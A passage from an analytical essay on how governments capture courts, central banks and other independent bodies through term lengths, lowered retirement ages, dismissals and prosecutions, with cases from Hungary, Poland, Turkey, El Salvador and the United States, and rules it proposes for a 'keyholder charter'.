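| Poland | February 2017 | Three seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled | December 2019 |

The last column assumes that the other judges left when they actually did. Both dates fall a little over four years after each government took office, close to what the formula predicts, and after the next general election. Fidesz and Law and Justice won those elections, so staggering would have delayed the two majorities without preventing them.

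Law and Justice had elected only seven judges when it gained the tribunal's presidency at the end of Andrzej Rzepliński's term in December 2016, but it did not have to wait for an eighth. Parliament had passed laws to prepare for that date. Verfassungsblog (2016) describes one that obliged the tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge whom Poland's president had sworn in. Verfassungsblog's *Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal under PiS control descends into legal chaos* (2017) describes another, which bypassed the tribunal's vice-president by letting President Duda choose who would organise the election of Rzepliński's successor. Staggering members' terms is of limited use if one member has special powers and everyone knows when that member will leave.

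Hungary's parliament also took over choosing the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, notes that it did so by amending the old constitution instead of waiting for the new one. Otherwise the judges could have elected a president of their own for another three years.

The formula also assumes that a government can count on the people it appoints. Szente's figures show that this assumption is safer when the government chooses them alone. He examined 37 decisions from 2010 to 2014 in which the judges disagreed about the new majority's laws. When Fidesz came to power, parties of the right had nominated four of the nine judges in office. Fidesz then filled the two vacancies, which brought the right's nominees to six of 11. But two of the original four, Elemér Balogh and Péter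 Kovács, had needed support from both sides to be nominated, and they supported the government in only 43 and 36 percent of the cases. Most of the judges whom Fidesz later chose alone supported it in more than 80 percent. Looking only at split decisions exaggerates such differences, but adding the few unanimous ones barely changed the scores.

A rule that forces parties to agree on candidates also delays capture, because some of the members a government's own side chose earlier will not vote in its favor. The rule constrained Fidesz again after it lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015. According to The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court*, Fidesz needed the votes of the green party LMP to fill the court's last four seats in November 2016.

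### Members who leave early

The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve Board serve even longer terms of 14 years, with one term ending every second January. The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them. On this schedule, a president has appointed a majority of four after eight years, or two full terms.

In practice it happens about twice as fast, because few governors stay for 14 years. Many return to universities or take better-paid jobs. Donald Trump, in his first term, and Joe Biden each put four new governors on the board, although only two terms expire every four years. Trump's fourth governor joined in December 2020, a month after Trump lost the election. Long terms don't stop members from leaving early, and anyone who can make their lives unpleasant or offer them something better can speed up the turnover.

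The Federal Reserve keeps its terms staggered by having anyone who replaces a governor mid-term serve only the rest of that term. On Poland's tribunal, a replacement starts a new nine-year term, so no rule restores the spacing once terms have bunched together. Six judges joined the tribunal in November and December 1997, and six successors joined in the same two months of 2006. One of the successors resigned within months, so five terms rather than six ended in late 2015, as many as evenly staggered terms would produce in three years.

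The American rule also removes a reason to resign strategically. When the chair of Hungary's Media Council resigned in 2021, the successor received a nine-year term. Under the American rule, that term would have been about one year.

### Renewable terms

A member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. DRI's *Constitutional Review in New Democracies* (2013) therefore lists non-renewable terms among the protections for constitutional judges. Hungary's constitutional judges could serve a second nine-year term until 2012, when Fidesz introduced single terms of 12 years. Szente, who strongly criticises Fidesz's other changes to the court, approves of this one.

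The argument for renewable terms is that they keep good members and allow a short first term, after which the appointing body can correct a mistake. Reappointment also doesn't guarantee loyalty. The Socialists nominated Mihály Bihari for his first term on the Hungarian court and Fidesz gave him a second in 2010, but he then supported the government in only a quarter of the cases Szente studied. However, Bihari could not serve a third term, so he had no further reappointment to seek. The danger comes in the years before a reappointment, when members know that they may not be reappointed if they decide against the government.

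A ban on second terms doesn't cover other rewards. Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz put on the court in 2014, became its president and then, in 2024, president of Hungary. This shows that the party that appointed a judge could offer him a higher office while he was still on the court, though not that Sulyok decided any case with a promotion in mind.

### Members who stay on, and seats left empty

In Germany and many other countries, constitutional judges whose terms have ended stay until a successor takes office, according to Verfassungsblog (2022). The Federal Reserve has the same rule. This rule stops politicians from paralysing an institution by refusing to appoint anyone. The drawback is that the party that chose the old members can gain from a deadlock, as happened in Spain.

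Kosař and Leisure's *Judicial Overstay* collects hundreds of cases in which judges stayed beyond the limit that applied when they took office. Some extensions were sensible, such as those that let judges finish long cases. Others served the government, as when Hungary lengthened terms and abolished the age limit of 70 after Fidesz had filled much of the court. Brazil raised the retirement age for its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 75, which deprived President Dilma Rousseff of appointments. An extension attracts less attention than a dismissal because the same people stay in their seats. It also works as a reward when a politician decides who gets one.

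If members must leave when their terms end, their seats may stay empty, sometimes because the parties are waiting for a bargain. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that Italy's parliament often lets several vacancies build up on the Constitutional Court so that the parties can divide them as a package. Each judge serves nine years from taking the oath, so judges appointed together also finish their terms together.

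In Poland, the governing coalition and the president have both held up appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal. The coalition, which replaced Law and Justice in December 2023, did not fill the tribunal's vacancies until March 2026, when it elected six judges at once. Only nine judges were left by then, all elected under the previous government, while important cases need at least 11, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026). Gregorík's *V Poľsku zložili sľuby sudcovia Ústavného súdu bez účasti prezidenta* reports that President Karol Nawrocki's office accused the coalition of waiting until it could expect a majority. The government replied that Nawrocki was breaking the law by swearing in only two of the six, just enough to reach 11.

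By October the coalition had elected eight judges, a majority of the 15, and Nawrocki had sworn in three of them. The tribunal's president, whom the previous government had helped to install, did not recognise the other five. If only three of the eight count, the seven older judges still have a majority. Jaraczewski (2026) calls the oath "largely ceremonial" in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*. On 30 October one of the unrecognised judges entered the tribunal with her colleagues and announced that she was suspending its president for 30 days.

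### Long terms protect whoever holds the seat

Long terms delay the reversal of a takeover by as much as they delay the takeover itself. By the same formula, a party that fills all 15 seats and then loses power keeps its majority for up to another 4.8 years if terms last nine years, and for up to 6.4 years if they last 12.

When Fidesz lost the election of April 2026, its former politicians and allies held the presidency, every seat on the Constitutional Court and the top posts in the central bank, the prosecution service, the State Audit Office, the media authority and the Curia, by the count of Csaky (2026), in *What Orbán’s departure means for Hungary and for Europe*. Several of them had years left to serve:

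| Office | Length of term | Year chosen | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Curia | 9 years | 2020 | End of 2029 |
| Chair of the Media Council | 9 years | 2021 | 2030 |
| President of the State Audit Office | 12 years | 2022 | 2034 |
| Prosecutor general | 9 years | 2025 | 2034 |

The next election is due in 2030, so a new government that respected these terms would have worked with its opponent's chief prosecutor and chief auditor for its whole time in office.

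*Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) explains how officials chosen by the losing party could have forced a new election. The heads of the central bank and the State Audit Office sit on the Budget Council, which could veto the state budget. If parliament had not adopted a budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. An ordinary majority also could not have changed about 35 areas of law, including parts of tax and family policy, because they required a two-thirds vote.

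In July the new Tisza government used its two-thirds majority in parliament to cut constitutional judges' terms from 12 years to nine and the Curia president's from nine to six. It also ended some incumbents' terms early. Fidesz had defended the long terms as a guarantee of stability.

Defenders of long terms can reply that the delay justifies this drawback because a government may lose an election before it gets its majority. With evenly spaced nine-year terms, a party that starts with no appointees and governs for one four-year term never gets a majority. This argument depends on elections that the government can lose. Fidesz governed for 16 years, longer than any term in the table, and by the end had chosen every judge on the court. Csaky describes the elections of that period as "free but unfair", with an electoral system that favoured Fidesz and state resources used for its campaigns.

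The time can also help keep elections competitive, if the members already in office use it. In January 2013, three months before Fidesz's appointees became a majority, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have required voters to register in advance. Fidesz dropped the plan for the 2014 election. In 2014 the court, which by then had a majority of Fidesz appointees, upheld restrictions on election posters, a rule that gave the winning party extra seats, and a new way of electing Budapest's city assembly. A court that had stayed independent until that autumn might have decided some of these cases differently.

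Long terms therefore protect an institution well from a party that wins once, but much less from one that keeps winning. Lengthening terms from nine years to 12 adds little protection, since the party must win two elections either way, and it means a captured institution stays captured for longer.

### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should give each keyholder a single term a little more than twice as long as the interval between elections, or about nine years where elections come every four. The terms should end at regular intervals, on dates fixed for each seat regardless of who holds it. If a keyholder leaves early, a lottery among candidates who have already qualified should choose a replacement to serve only the rest of that term, so that nobody gains by arranging a resignation. No keyholder should stay beyond the end date, and any change to the length of terms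 should apply only to later appointees. The chair should rotate often and have no power to decide which keyholders take part.

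## Lowered retirement ages in Hungary and Poland and the EU court's rulings

Ordinary judges usually serve until a retirement age instead of for a fixed term, so a government can remove many of them at once by lowering that age, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Hungary lowered the age in 2012 and Poland in 2018, and both lost in the EU's Court of Justice. About a fifth of the Hungarian judges went back to work, and few court leaders regained their posts. In Poland, the Supreme Court judges were back at work within four months.

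### Hungary lowers the age from 70 to 62

Since 1869, Hungarian judges had been allowed to serve until 70. In April 2011, just before the final vote on the new constitution, the majority added a rule that no judge could serve beyond the "general retirement age", which was then 62. Judges who had turned 62 before 1 January 2012 had to leave on 30 June 2012, and those who turned 62 during that year had to leave on 31 December. The same dates applied to prosecutors. The constitution exempted the president of the Curia and the prosecutor general.

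According to Halmai, the change forced out around 274 judges, about a tenth of the judiciary. Senior judges tend to be older, so it removed a larger share of them: 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, six of the 20 county court presidents and four of the five appeal court presidents. The total is approximate because the European Commission used the figure of 274 for judges in early 2012, as MediaLaws reported, but later used it for judges and prosecutors together (European Commission, 2013).

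Parliament also prevented the outgoing leadership from choosing the replacements. In June 2011 it suspended all judicial appointments until January 2012. After that, the head of the new National Judicial Office, whom Fidesz's two-thirds majority had elected, could pick any of the three best-ranked candidates for a post or reject them all.

The Hungarian government said it was ending a privilege, since other public employees could not stay until 70 and some judges drew a pension and a salary at the same time. It argued that a common age limit would be fairer and would open senior posts to younger lawyers. These are respectable reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why the government introduced it so quickly. Parliament had already decided to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65, and it gave other workers four years' notice and phased in that change over eight years. The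 oldest judges had little more than a year's notice that they would lose up to eight years of service.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

More than a hundred judges complained to Hungary's Constitutional Court. On 16 July 2012, sixteen days after the first group of judges had left, the court struck down the retirement provisions in the law on judges, retroactive to January. The vote was eight to seven, according to Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges’ retirement age*. Fidesz had chosen most of the dissenters without the opposition's agreement.

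The majority held that the abrupt lowering of the retirement age interfered with judges' independence. The new limit was also in the constitution, which the court could not review, so the majority looked for a fault in the statutes. It observed that Hungary had no "general" retirement age. The pension law set ages from 62 to 65, depending on a person's year of birth. It was also an ordinary statute, whereas rules on judges' tenure needed a two-thirds vote.

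Three dissenters replied that the court had no power to review a limit in the constitution, and Halmai, a strong critic of the government, concedes that they had a point. Two others argued that independence protects judges from interference in their cases but does not stop a general law from ending their appointments. On that view, judges would have little protection, because a government that could not tell a judge how to decide a case could still retire the judge before the hearing.

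The ruling did not return any of the judges to office. Hungary's president had ended each judge's service by a separate decision, and those decisions remained valid after the law they were based on was no longer in force. The president said he had no power to withdraw them. The head of the National Judicial Office told the judges to go to the labour courts and said their successors would stay regardless. The day after the ruling, Orbán insisted that the new system would remain.

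### The EU court treats it as age discrimination

The European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary in January 2012 and sued on 7 June. The Court of Justice of the European Union expedited the case and ruled against Hungary five months later, on 6 November, in *European Commission v Hungary* (2012), case C-286/12.

The Commission relied on an EU directive against discrimination at work, which allows a state to treat people differently by age if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The court accepted both of Hungary's aims as legitimate, a uniform retirement age and a better balance between old and young, but ruled that the means did not meet the test.

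The court accepted that lowering the retirement age was an appropriate way to make retirement ages uniform, but found that Hungary had not shown that it needed to act so abruptly. Hungarian judges had reasonably expected to work until 70. After the law took effect, they had between six months and a year to prepare for a pension at least 30 percent below their salary.

On the balance of ages, the court worked out how many posts would become vacant each year. Eight age groups of judges would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013, and vacancies would become scarcer still as the limit rose from 62 to 65. Lawyers looking for a post in 2012 would have many openings, while those who came a few years later would find the posts occupied by people with decades left to serve.

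The EU court did not discuss judicial independence, although Hungary's Constitutional Court and Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the EU court on the case, had both raised it. Halmai calls this a missed opportunity, but he also reports the defence that the EU court was applying settled law and staying out of a member state's constitutional affairs. The narrow ground made the case easier to win, but it also meant that Hungary could comply by treating the judges fairly as employees, regardless of who now ran the courts.

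### What the Hungarian judges got back

In March 2013 Hungary's parliament passed a law that lowered the limit to 65 in steps over ten years. The European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018) lists the choices it gave to judges who had already gone:

- They could return as judges with back pay. A former court president could have that post back only if nobody had filled it.
- They could stay retired and take a year's salary, with the right to sue for any further loss.
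- They could accept a stand-by post, which topped up their pension and obliged them to work for up to two years in every three if called.

According to Halmai, 164 judges sued, and the labour courts found all the dismissals unlawful. Only 56 judges asked for reinstatement, and all of them got it. Most of those who had led a court or a division did not get that position back because someone else now held it. The Strasbourg case involved an overlapping group, of whom 52 took compensation, 28 returned and one chose a stand-by post. A court president who returned after as much as nine months away might have had to work under his or her successor, so it is not surprising that most judges preferred compensation.

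The Hungarian government had assured the EU court in July 2012 that recruiting new judges would not affect anyone's chance of reinstatement. This turned out to be true only of ordinary judicial posts, not leadership posts. In April 2013 the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, was still urging Hungary to reinstate the judges, as JURIST's *EU official* (2013) reported. In July the European Parliament asked Hungary to give court leaders their posts back even where successors held them. But the Commission closed its case on 20 November 2013, because it had sued over age discrimination and the new law had fixed that.

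### Poland lets the president decide who stays

Poland's new law on the Supreme Court took effect on 3 April 2018 and lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 65. Judges who had turned 65 by 3 July had to retire on 4 July. A judge could ask the president, Andrzej Duda, for permission to stay for three years, and later for another three. Duda did not have to follow any criteria or give reasons, and nobody could appeal against his decision. Under the old rules, a judge needed only a health certificate to stay past 70, until 72.

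The law affected 27 of the 72 judges. Nine formally asked to stay, according to the European Commission's *Rule of Law in Poland / Article 7 (1) TEU Reasoned Proposal* (2018). Seven more declared they were fit and willing to work but refused to make a formal request, which they considered unconstitutional and humiliating. The authorities treated 15 of the 27 as retired from 4 July. Duda decided on the other 12 in September and let five stay.

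Poland's government gave much the same reasons as Hungary's, saying it wanted to match the general retirement age and bring in younger judges. Law and Justice also said it needed to remove judges who had been active under communism, according to BloombergQuint's *Polish cuts to judges retirement age violate EU law, court says*. Somebody who was 65 in 2018 had been 36 when communism ended, so many of the judges concerned had begun their careers before then. But if that was the aim, age was a crude test, and the law let Duda keep any of these judges he chose.

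Małgorzata Gersdorf, the court's First President, was one of the 15. She did not ask Duda for permission to finish her constitutional term, and on 4 July she came to work as usual, with a crowd of supporters outside. In August the Supreme Court suspended the retirement rules while it asked the EU court about them. The justice minister, who was also prosecutor general, asked the Constitutional Tribunal to rule that the Supreme Court could not do this.

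Meanwhile the government was preparing a new majority on the court. Duda had raised the number of posts from 93 to 120 in March. A July law cut from 110 to 80 the number of judges who had to be in office before the court could start choosing a new First President. In August Duda advertised Gersdorf's post as vacant.

### The interim measures of October and December 2018

On 2 October the Commission sued Poland and asked for an interim measure, a court order that suspends a disputed act until the final judgment. The EU court's vice-president granted one on 19 October without first hearing Poland. She ordered Poland to suspend the retirement rules, let the judges work in the same posts on the same terms, appoint nobody to replace them or Gersdorf, and report monthly on what it had done.

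Three days later Gersdorf summoned the judges back, and all 22 who had been out of office returned without waiting for the government. In November the government told the Commission that the order had no effect without new legislation and that the EU court might have lacked the power to issue it. But on 21 November the governing party introduced a bill that restored the retirement age of 70 for these judges and treated their service as uninterrupted, and the lower house passed it the same day.

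On 17 December the EU court's Grand Chamber confirmed the order. According to the court's press release, *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the provisions of national legislation* (2018), the Commission had to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The court also compared the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause. If it suspended the law and Poland later won, Poland would only have kept its old retirement rules for some months longer, but if it left the law in force and Poland later lost, the country's highest court would have given final judgments while its independence was in doubt. Duda signed the bill on the day of the ruling.

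When the president of the Criminal Chamber came back, he kept a newly appointed judge off hearings because other candidates were challenging the appointment. The National Council of the Judiciary declared that the president was a retired judge and could not make any decisions. The Supreme Court understood this as a threat of disciplinary action.

The interim order saved the incumbents and Gersdorf's term, but it did not stop the government from changing the court by filling new seats. Duda appointed 39 judges to the court that autumn, 29 of them to its two new chambers. None took the post of a judge who had been forced out, so the order gave no ground for removing them.

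### The test for security of tenure

The EU court gave its final judgment in *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)*, case C-619/18, on 24 June 2019. Poland argued that it had already repealed the law and that organising its courts was a national matter. The court answered that it judges a state's conduct as it stood when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired. It also held that a state must respect EU law when it organises its courts, because the EU treaty requires effective legal protection and only independent courts can provide it. The court had established this principle in February 2018, in a case that Portuguese judges brought over a pay cut, so the Commission could not have relied on that precedent in 2012.

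Security of tenure, the court said, means that judges stay until the compulsory retirement age or the end of a fixed term. Exceptions need legitimate and compelling grounds and must be proportionate. A state may apply a lower retirement age to sitting judges only if the change

1. has a legitimate objective,
2. is proportionate to that objective, and
3. does not give people reasonable doubts about whether the court is free from outside influence and neutral.

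Poland lost partly because the law did not fit its stated purpose. It lowered the retirement age by five years but let the president add up to six, so a judge he favoured could stay until 71, a year beyond the old limit. Other Polish workers were entitled to retire at the general age but did not have to. Passages in the law's explanatory memorandum also suggested that the aim was to sideline a particular group of judges. The law removed a large part of one court, including a First President whose term the constitution guaranteed.

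Poland's best argument was that 17 of the 27 judges had joined the court between 1990 and 2002, when the age limit was also 65, so the new law let them serve as long as they had expected when they joined. The EU court replied that the law still ended their service earlier than the previous rules did. The EU court's view is sounder, because a judge whose age limit has been raised and could be lowered again at any time has a reason to please the parliamentary majority.

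The court treated President Duda's power over extensions as a separate breach because his decisions had no objective criteria, no stated reasons and no review by a court. It did not forbid presidents from granting extensions. Duda had to consult the National Council of the Judiciary, but its opinions often gave no reasons either. Poland argued that Duda could not know how any judge had voted, because judges deliberate in secret. However, he could see which judges sat on a case and how it ended, and a judge waiting for his decision would know that.

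Poland also pointed out that the EU court's own judges serve six-year terms and depend on governments for reappointment. The court replied that all member states must agree to each appointment after an expert panel has given its opinion. In practice, each government proposes its own candidate, so Poland had found a weakness in the EU court's design, but this didn't undermine the case against the Polish law.

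### The same method in Poland's ordinary courts

A law of July 2017 had already lowered the retirement age in the ordinary courts from 67 to 65 for men and 60 for women, as eucrim's *CJEU* summarises. The justice minister could let individual judges stay longer. OKO.press' *EU Court of Justice yet again slams judicial reforms* notes that the minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also prosecutor general, so the head of the prosecution service decided which judges could keep hearing the service's cases.

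In November 2019, in case C-192/18, the EU court found that the different retirement ages for men and women were sex discrimination and that the minister's discretion over extending judges' terms endangered judicial independence. The Commission had not obtained an interim measure in this case, and the judgment came more than two years after the law. By then Poland had moved the power over extensions to the National Council of the Judiciary, and parliament now chose most of its members.

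### Why the outcomes differed

| | Hungary, 2012 | Poland's Supreme Court, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges affected | About 274, across the country | 27, in one court |
| Legal ground in the EU court | Age discrimination | Judicial independence |
| Commission sues | 23 days before the first retirements | 90 days after them |
| First ruling by the EU court | Judgment after 152 days | Interim measure after 17 days |
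| Successors | In most of the leadership posts | In none of the judges' posts |
| Judges return | From spring 2013 | From 22 October 2018 |

The Commission sued Hungary sooner than Poland, relative to the day the judges had to leave. It lost that advantage because it asked the court only for an expedited judgment, not for an interim measure. If the court had granted an interim measure as quickly as it did in the Polish case, the order would have come on 24 June 2012, six days before the first Hungarian judges left.

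The legal ground probably affected the speed. An interim measure requires irreparable harm, and a court can usually repair lost salary by ordering payment, but it cannot supply an independent court for cases that have already ended. The ground also affected the remedy the judges could get. The 2012 judgment declared a breach and left the remedy to Hungary, which took four months to pass a law. The 2018 order required Poland to let the judges return to the same posts and barred it from appointing anyone else to them.

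The Polish judges also had a leader who could call them back to work without the government when the EU court's order came, because Gersdorf had never accepted that her term was over. Hungary, by contrast, had removed András Baka as head of its highest court six months before the first retirements. Its retired judges were scattered across many courts, several of which had new leaders.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because all of them were present at once. Gersdorf's refusal might have achieved nothing without the order, and the order might have taken effect more slowly without her refusal. Hungary's government could also amend the constitution, which Poland's could not, and the Commission and the Polish judges had seen what happened in Hungary. The Polish case does not prove that governments obey interim measures either, since Law and Justice gave way over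 27 judges while it was filling dozens of other seats on the same court.

### The rule for a keyholder charter

A new age limit or term length should apply only to keyholders appointed after the change, and no official should be able to grant exceptions. The charter should name an outside court or arbitrator that can suspend a removal within days, before hearing the full case. Until the final decision, the keyholder should stay in the same post with the same powers, and nobody should take over the seat. If the removal is ruled unlawful, the keyholder should return to that post even if a successor already holds it.

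## Dismissing, disciplining and prosecuting officeholders

Lowering the retirement age removes judges as a group. A government can also target individuals, and it may need to do so only a few times, because the others will see what happens to those who make unwelcome decisions. The mildest method is a disciplinary case, which may cut a judge's salary and keep the judge from working for a few years. Dismissal is harsher, and prosecution can lead to prison.

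### Discipline in Poland

Polish judges used to discipline each other, and the Law and Justice government said they protected one another. From 2018 the justice minister appointed the chief disciplinary officer for the ordinary courts and his two deputies, and could name a special officer to pursue a particular case. He also appointed the judges of the lower disciplinary courts. Appeals went to the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber, whose judges the captured judicial council had chosen.

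In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, was hearing an appeal against a decision by a judge whom that council had nominated. The EU court had just ruled in A.K. that national courts should check whether the council was independent. Juszczyszyn therefore ordered the lower house's administration to show him who had signed in support of the council's members. Within days the minister ended his secondment to the higher court, and a disciplinary officer brought charges. In February 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40 percent.

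In December 2019 parliament had already passed a law that made it a disciplinary offence for a judge to question another judge's appointment. The government argued that the courts would fall into chaos if judges could refuse to recognise each other. This is a real problem, since people who win a case need to know that the judgment will stand. But the law punished judges for making the check that A.K. required, and it provided no other way to make it.

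Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, angered the government in 2017 by ordering prosecutors to reopen an inquiry into a disputed vote in parliament. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with disclosing secrets from the investigation because he had let journalists hear his reasons. Polish judges have immunity from prosecution unless a disciplinary court lifts it. In April 2020 the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work on disciplinary cases against judges, but the chamber decided that the order did not cover immunity. That November it lifted Tuleya's immunity, suspended him and cut his pay by a quarter.

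In July 2021, the EU court gave its final judgment on the disciplinary system (case C-791/19). It found that the chamber was not independent and that the rules let Poland treat the content of a judge's ruling as misconduct. It also objected that the chamber's president could choose which lower disciplinary court heard a case. Poland abolished the chamber a year later, while under a daily fine from the EU court. Juszczyszyn had returned to work in May 2022, and Tuleya followed in November.

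Despite these cases, other judges marched through Warsaw in January 2020, and several later refused to recognise the council's nominees and temporarily lost their posts. Nobody knows how many judges doubted a colleague's appointment and kept quiet, but the European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2022 that Juszczyszyn was suspended mainly to punish him and to deter others from making the same check.

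### Dismissal in Turkey and El Salvador

Until July 2018, Turkey's central bank law gave the governor a five-year term. That month, as the country moved to a presidential system, a government decree deleted the term, and a presidential decree let Erdoğan appoint and dismiss senior officials himself. Opponents argued that the bank's law still allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds, but no court stopped him from removing three governors in less than two years.

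| Governor | Dismissed | Main interest rate | First reaction of the lira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | 6 July 2019 | 24% | Fell by about 3% |
| Murat Uysal | 7 November 2020 | 10.25% | Rose by about 5% |
| Naci Ağbal | 20 March 2021 | 19% | Fell by as much as 15%, then recovered about half |

Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, and he said openly that Çetinkaya had ignored instructions to cut them. Uysal cut rates to 8.25 percent, and the lira fell. Uysal's dismissal pleased investors, partly because the finance minister, Erdoğan's son-in-law, resigned the next day. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal two days after Ağbal raised the rate by two percentage points.

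Investors reacted sharply to Ağbal's removal, but this did not protect his colleagues. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed two deputy governors and another member of the committee that sets interest rates. A week later the committee cut the rate by two percentage points, with inflation near 20 percent, and it kept cutting until the end of the year. Inflation passed 80 percent in 2022. The war in Ukraine had raised energy prices, but few other central banks had cut rates with inflation so high.

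El Salvador's constitution protected Supreme Court judges more strongly than a presidential decree would have. They served nine-year terms, and the legislature could remove them only by a two-thirds vote and for causes already set out in law. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won exactly two thirds of the 84 seats in 2021. On 1 May, the new assembly's first day, 64 members voted to dismiss all five judges of the court's constitutional chamber. The assembly gave them no hearing and dismissed the attorney general the same night.

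Bukele's supporters said the judges had put lives at risk by blocking his pandemic measures, which included detaining people who broke the lockdown. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional within hours, but police escorted their replacements into the building. Some of the five then sent letters of resignation. In September the new chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had understood the constitution to forbid it.

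Other judges soon had reason to be careful too. In August 2021 the assembly ordered judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service. The Supreme Court, whose president the new majority had chosen, could let individual judges stay.

### Dismissal only for cause in the United States

For a long time, American presidents could remove members of many independent agencies only for cause, meaning a serious fault such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about this protection, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Court's opinion in both.

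The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump had nominated Rebecca Slaughter to the FTC in his first term, according to *A President Unbound*. In March 2025 he fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's only remaining Democrats. He alleged no fault and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

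Roberts argued for presidential control on the grounds that the constitution gives executive power to one elected person, and that officials who enforce the law use that power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot remove them, he argued, voters cannot tell whom to blame for what they do. Roberts also doubted that protected officials become neutral experts, since they often defer to Congress instead. And if Congress could protect FTC commissioners, he saw nothing to stop it from protecting officials at the environment agency or in most of the Justice Department. Slaughter replied that Congress could reasonably decide which officers need protection, and that it had relied on the old precedent when it created other agencies.

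The argument is strong for a commission that writes and enforces rules under some 80 statutes, but much weaker for officials whose job is to restrain the president, because he could then fire the people checking him. The ruling already extends beyond the FTC. In October 2026 the court declined to review a decision that let Trump fire Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

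The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing agency accused her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence on mortgage papers in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump called on her to resign. Five days later he announced that he had fired her. Cook denies fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026) reports that, according to her lawyer, one document contained an "isolated notation" and she had described the same flat as a holiday or second home elsewhere, including in filings for her confirmation.

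In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority rejected the government's claim that only the president could judge what counts as cause. It held that the threshold for cause is substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the fault shows real unfitness or is only an excuse to bring in a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts reasoned that otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and that governors who knew this would vote with it in mind.

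But Cook won because Trump hadn't given her proper notice or a chance to answer. The majority didn't decide whether the mortgage allegations were enough to remove her, and it rejected her argument that conduct before taking office can never count. Roberts added in a footnote that nothing forbade the president from "trying again".

Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" (Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job*, 2026) and then set out to provide the missing procedure. In October 2026 he appointed a committee of inquiry to hold a closed hearing, which Cook could attend with a lawyer and evidence (Anews' *Trump renews push to oust Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). All three members were his own appointees. One of them, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said that there was cause to fire her, and Trump had told reporters that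 she was "an automatic no vote" on lower interest rates (The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor*). Cook refused in November to take part, though the committee had reserved the right to hold her absence against her (the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

A right to a hearing therefore gives little protection if the accuser picks the panel and makes the final decision. Cook has been protected so far because courts can review the decision and keep her at work in the meantime. Slaughter was not kept at work while her case continued. A district judge ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order, and the FTC carried on without any Democrats. It is harder to tell whether the other Federal Reserve governors have changed how they vote, because a governor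 who supports a rate cut may simply think the economy needs one.

The majority based the Federal Reserve's exception on a tradition of independent national banks that goes back to the eighteenth century. A new body would have no such history, so if Congress created a keyholder body as a federal agency with the power to enforce rules, the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

### Prosecution in Turkey and Venezuela

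About 250 people, not counting the plotters, died in the attempted military coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016. The government blamed Fethullah Gülen's followers, whom it had accused for years of infiltrating the courts. The day after the coup attempt, the judicial council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, almost a fifth of the total, which suggests that somebody had drawn up the list beforehand. An emergency decree then allowed the council to dismiss anyone it considered to have ties to a terrorist organisation, without proving what that person had done. It eventually dismissed around 4,000 judges and prosecutors, and the police detained many of them.

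Two of the detained judges, Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan, sat on the Constitutional Court. Prosecuting a member of that court required its consent unless the member was caught in the act of a serious crime. Turkish courts got around this rule by treating membership of Gülen's movement as a continuing crime, so they could regard a suspect as caught in the act at any moment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this reasoning in 2019 and ruled that Altan's detention had been unlawful. By then Turkish courts had sentenced both men to more than ten years in prison.

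Altan and Tercan's fellow judges dismissed them by a unanimous vote in August 2016. The decision cited information from the two men's social circles and an opinion the other judges had formed over time. Two months later the court declined to review the government's emergency decrees, although it had reviewed such decrees in 1991. The constitution's wording gave it some grounds for refusing, so fear may not have been the only reason.

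The court later showed some independence. In January 2018 it ruled that the detention of two journalists had violated their rights. Lower-court judges refused to free them, knowing that in 2017 the council had suspended three judges who had ordered the release of another group of journalists.

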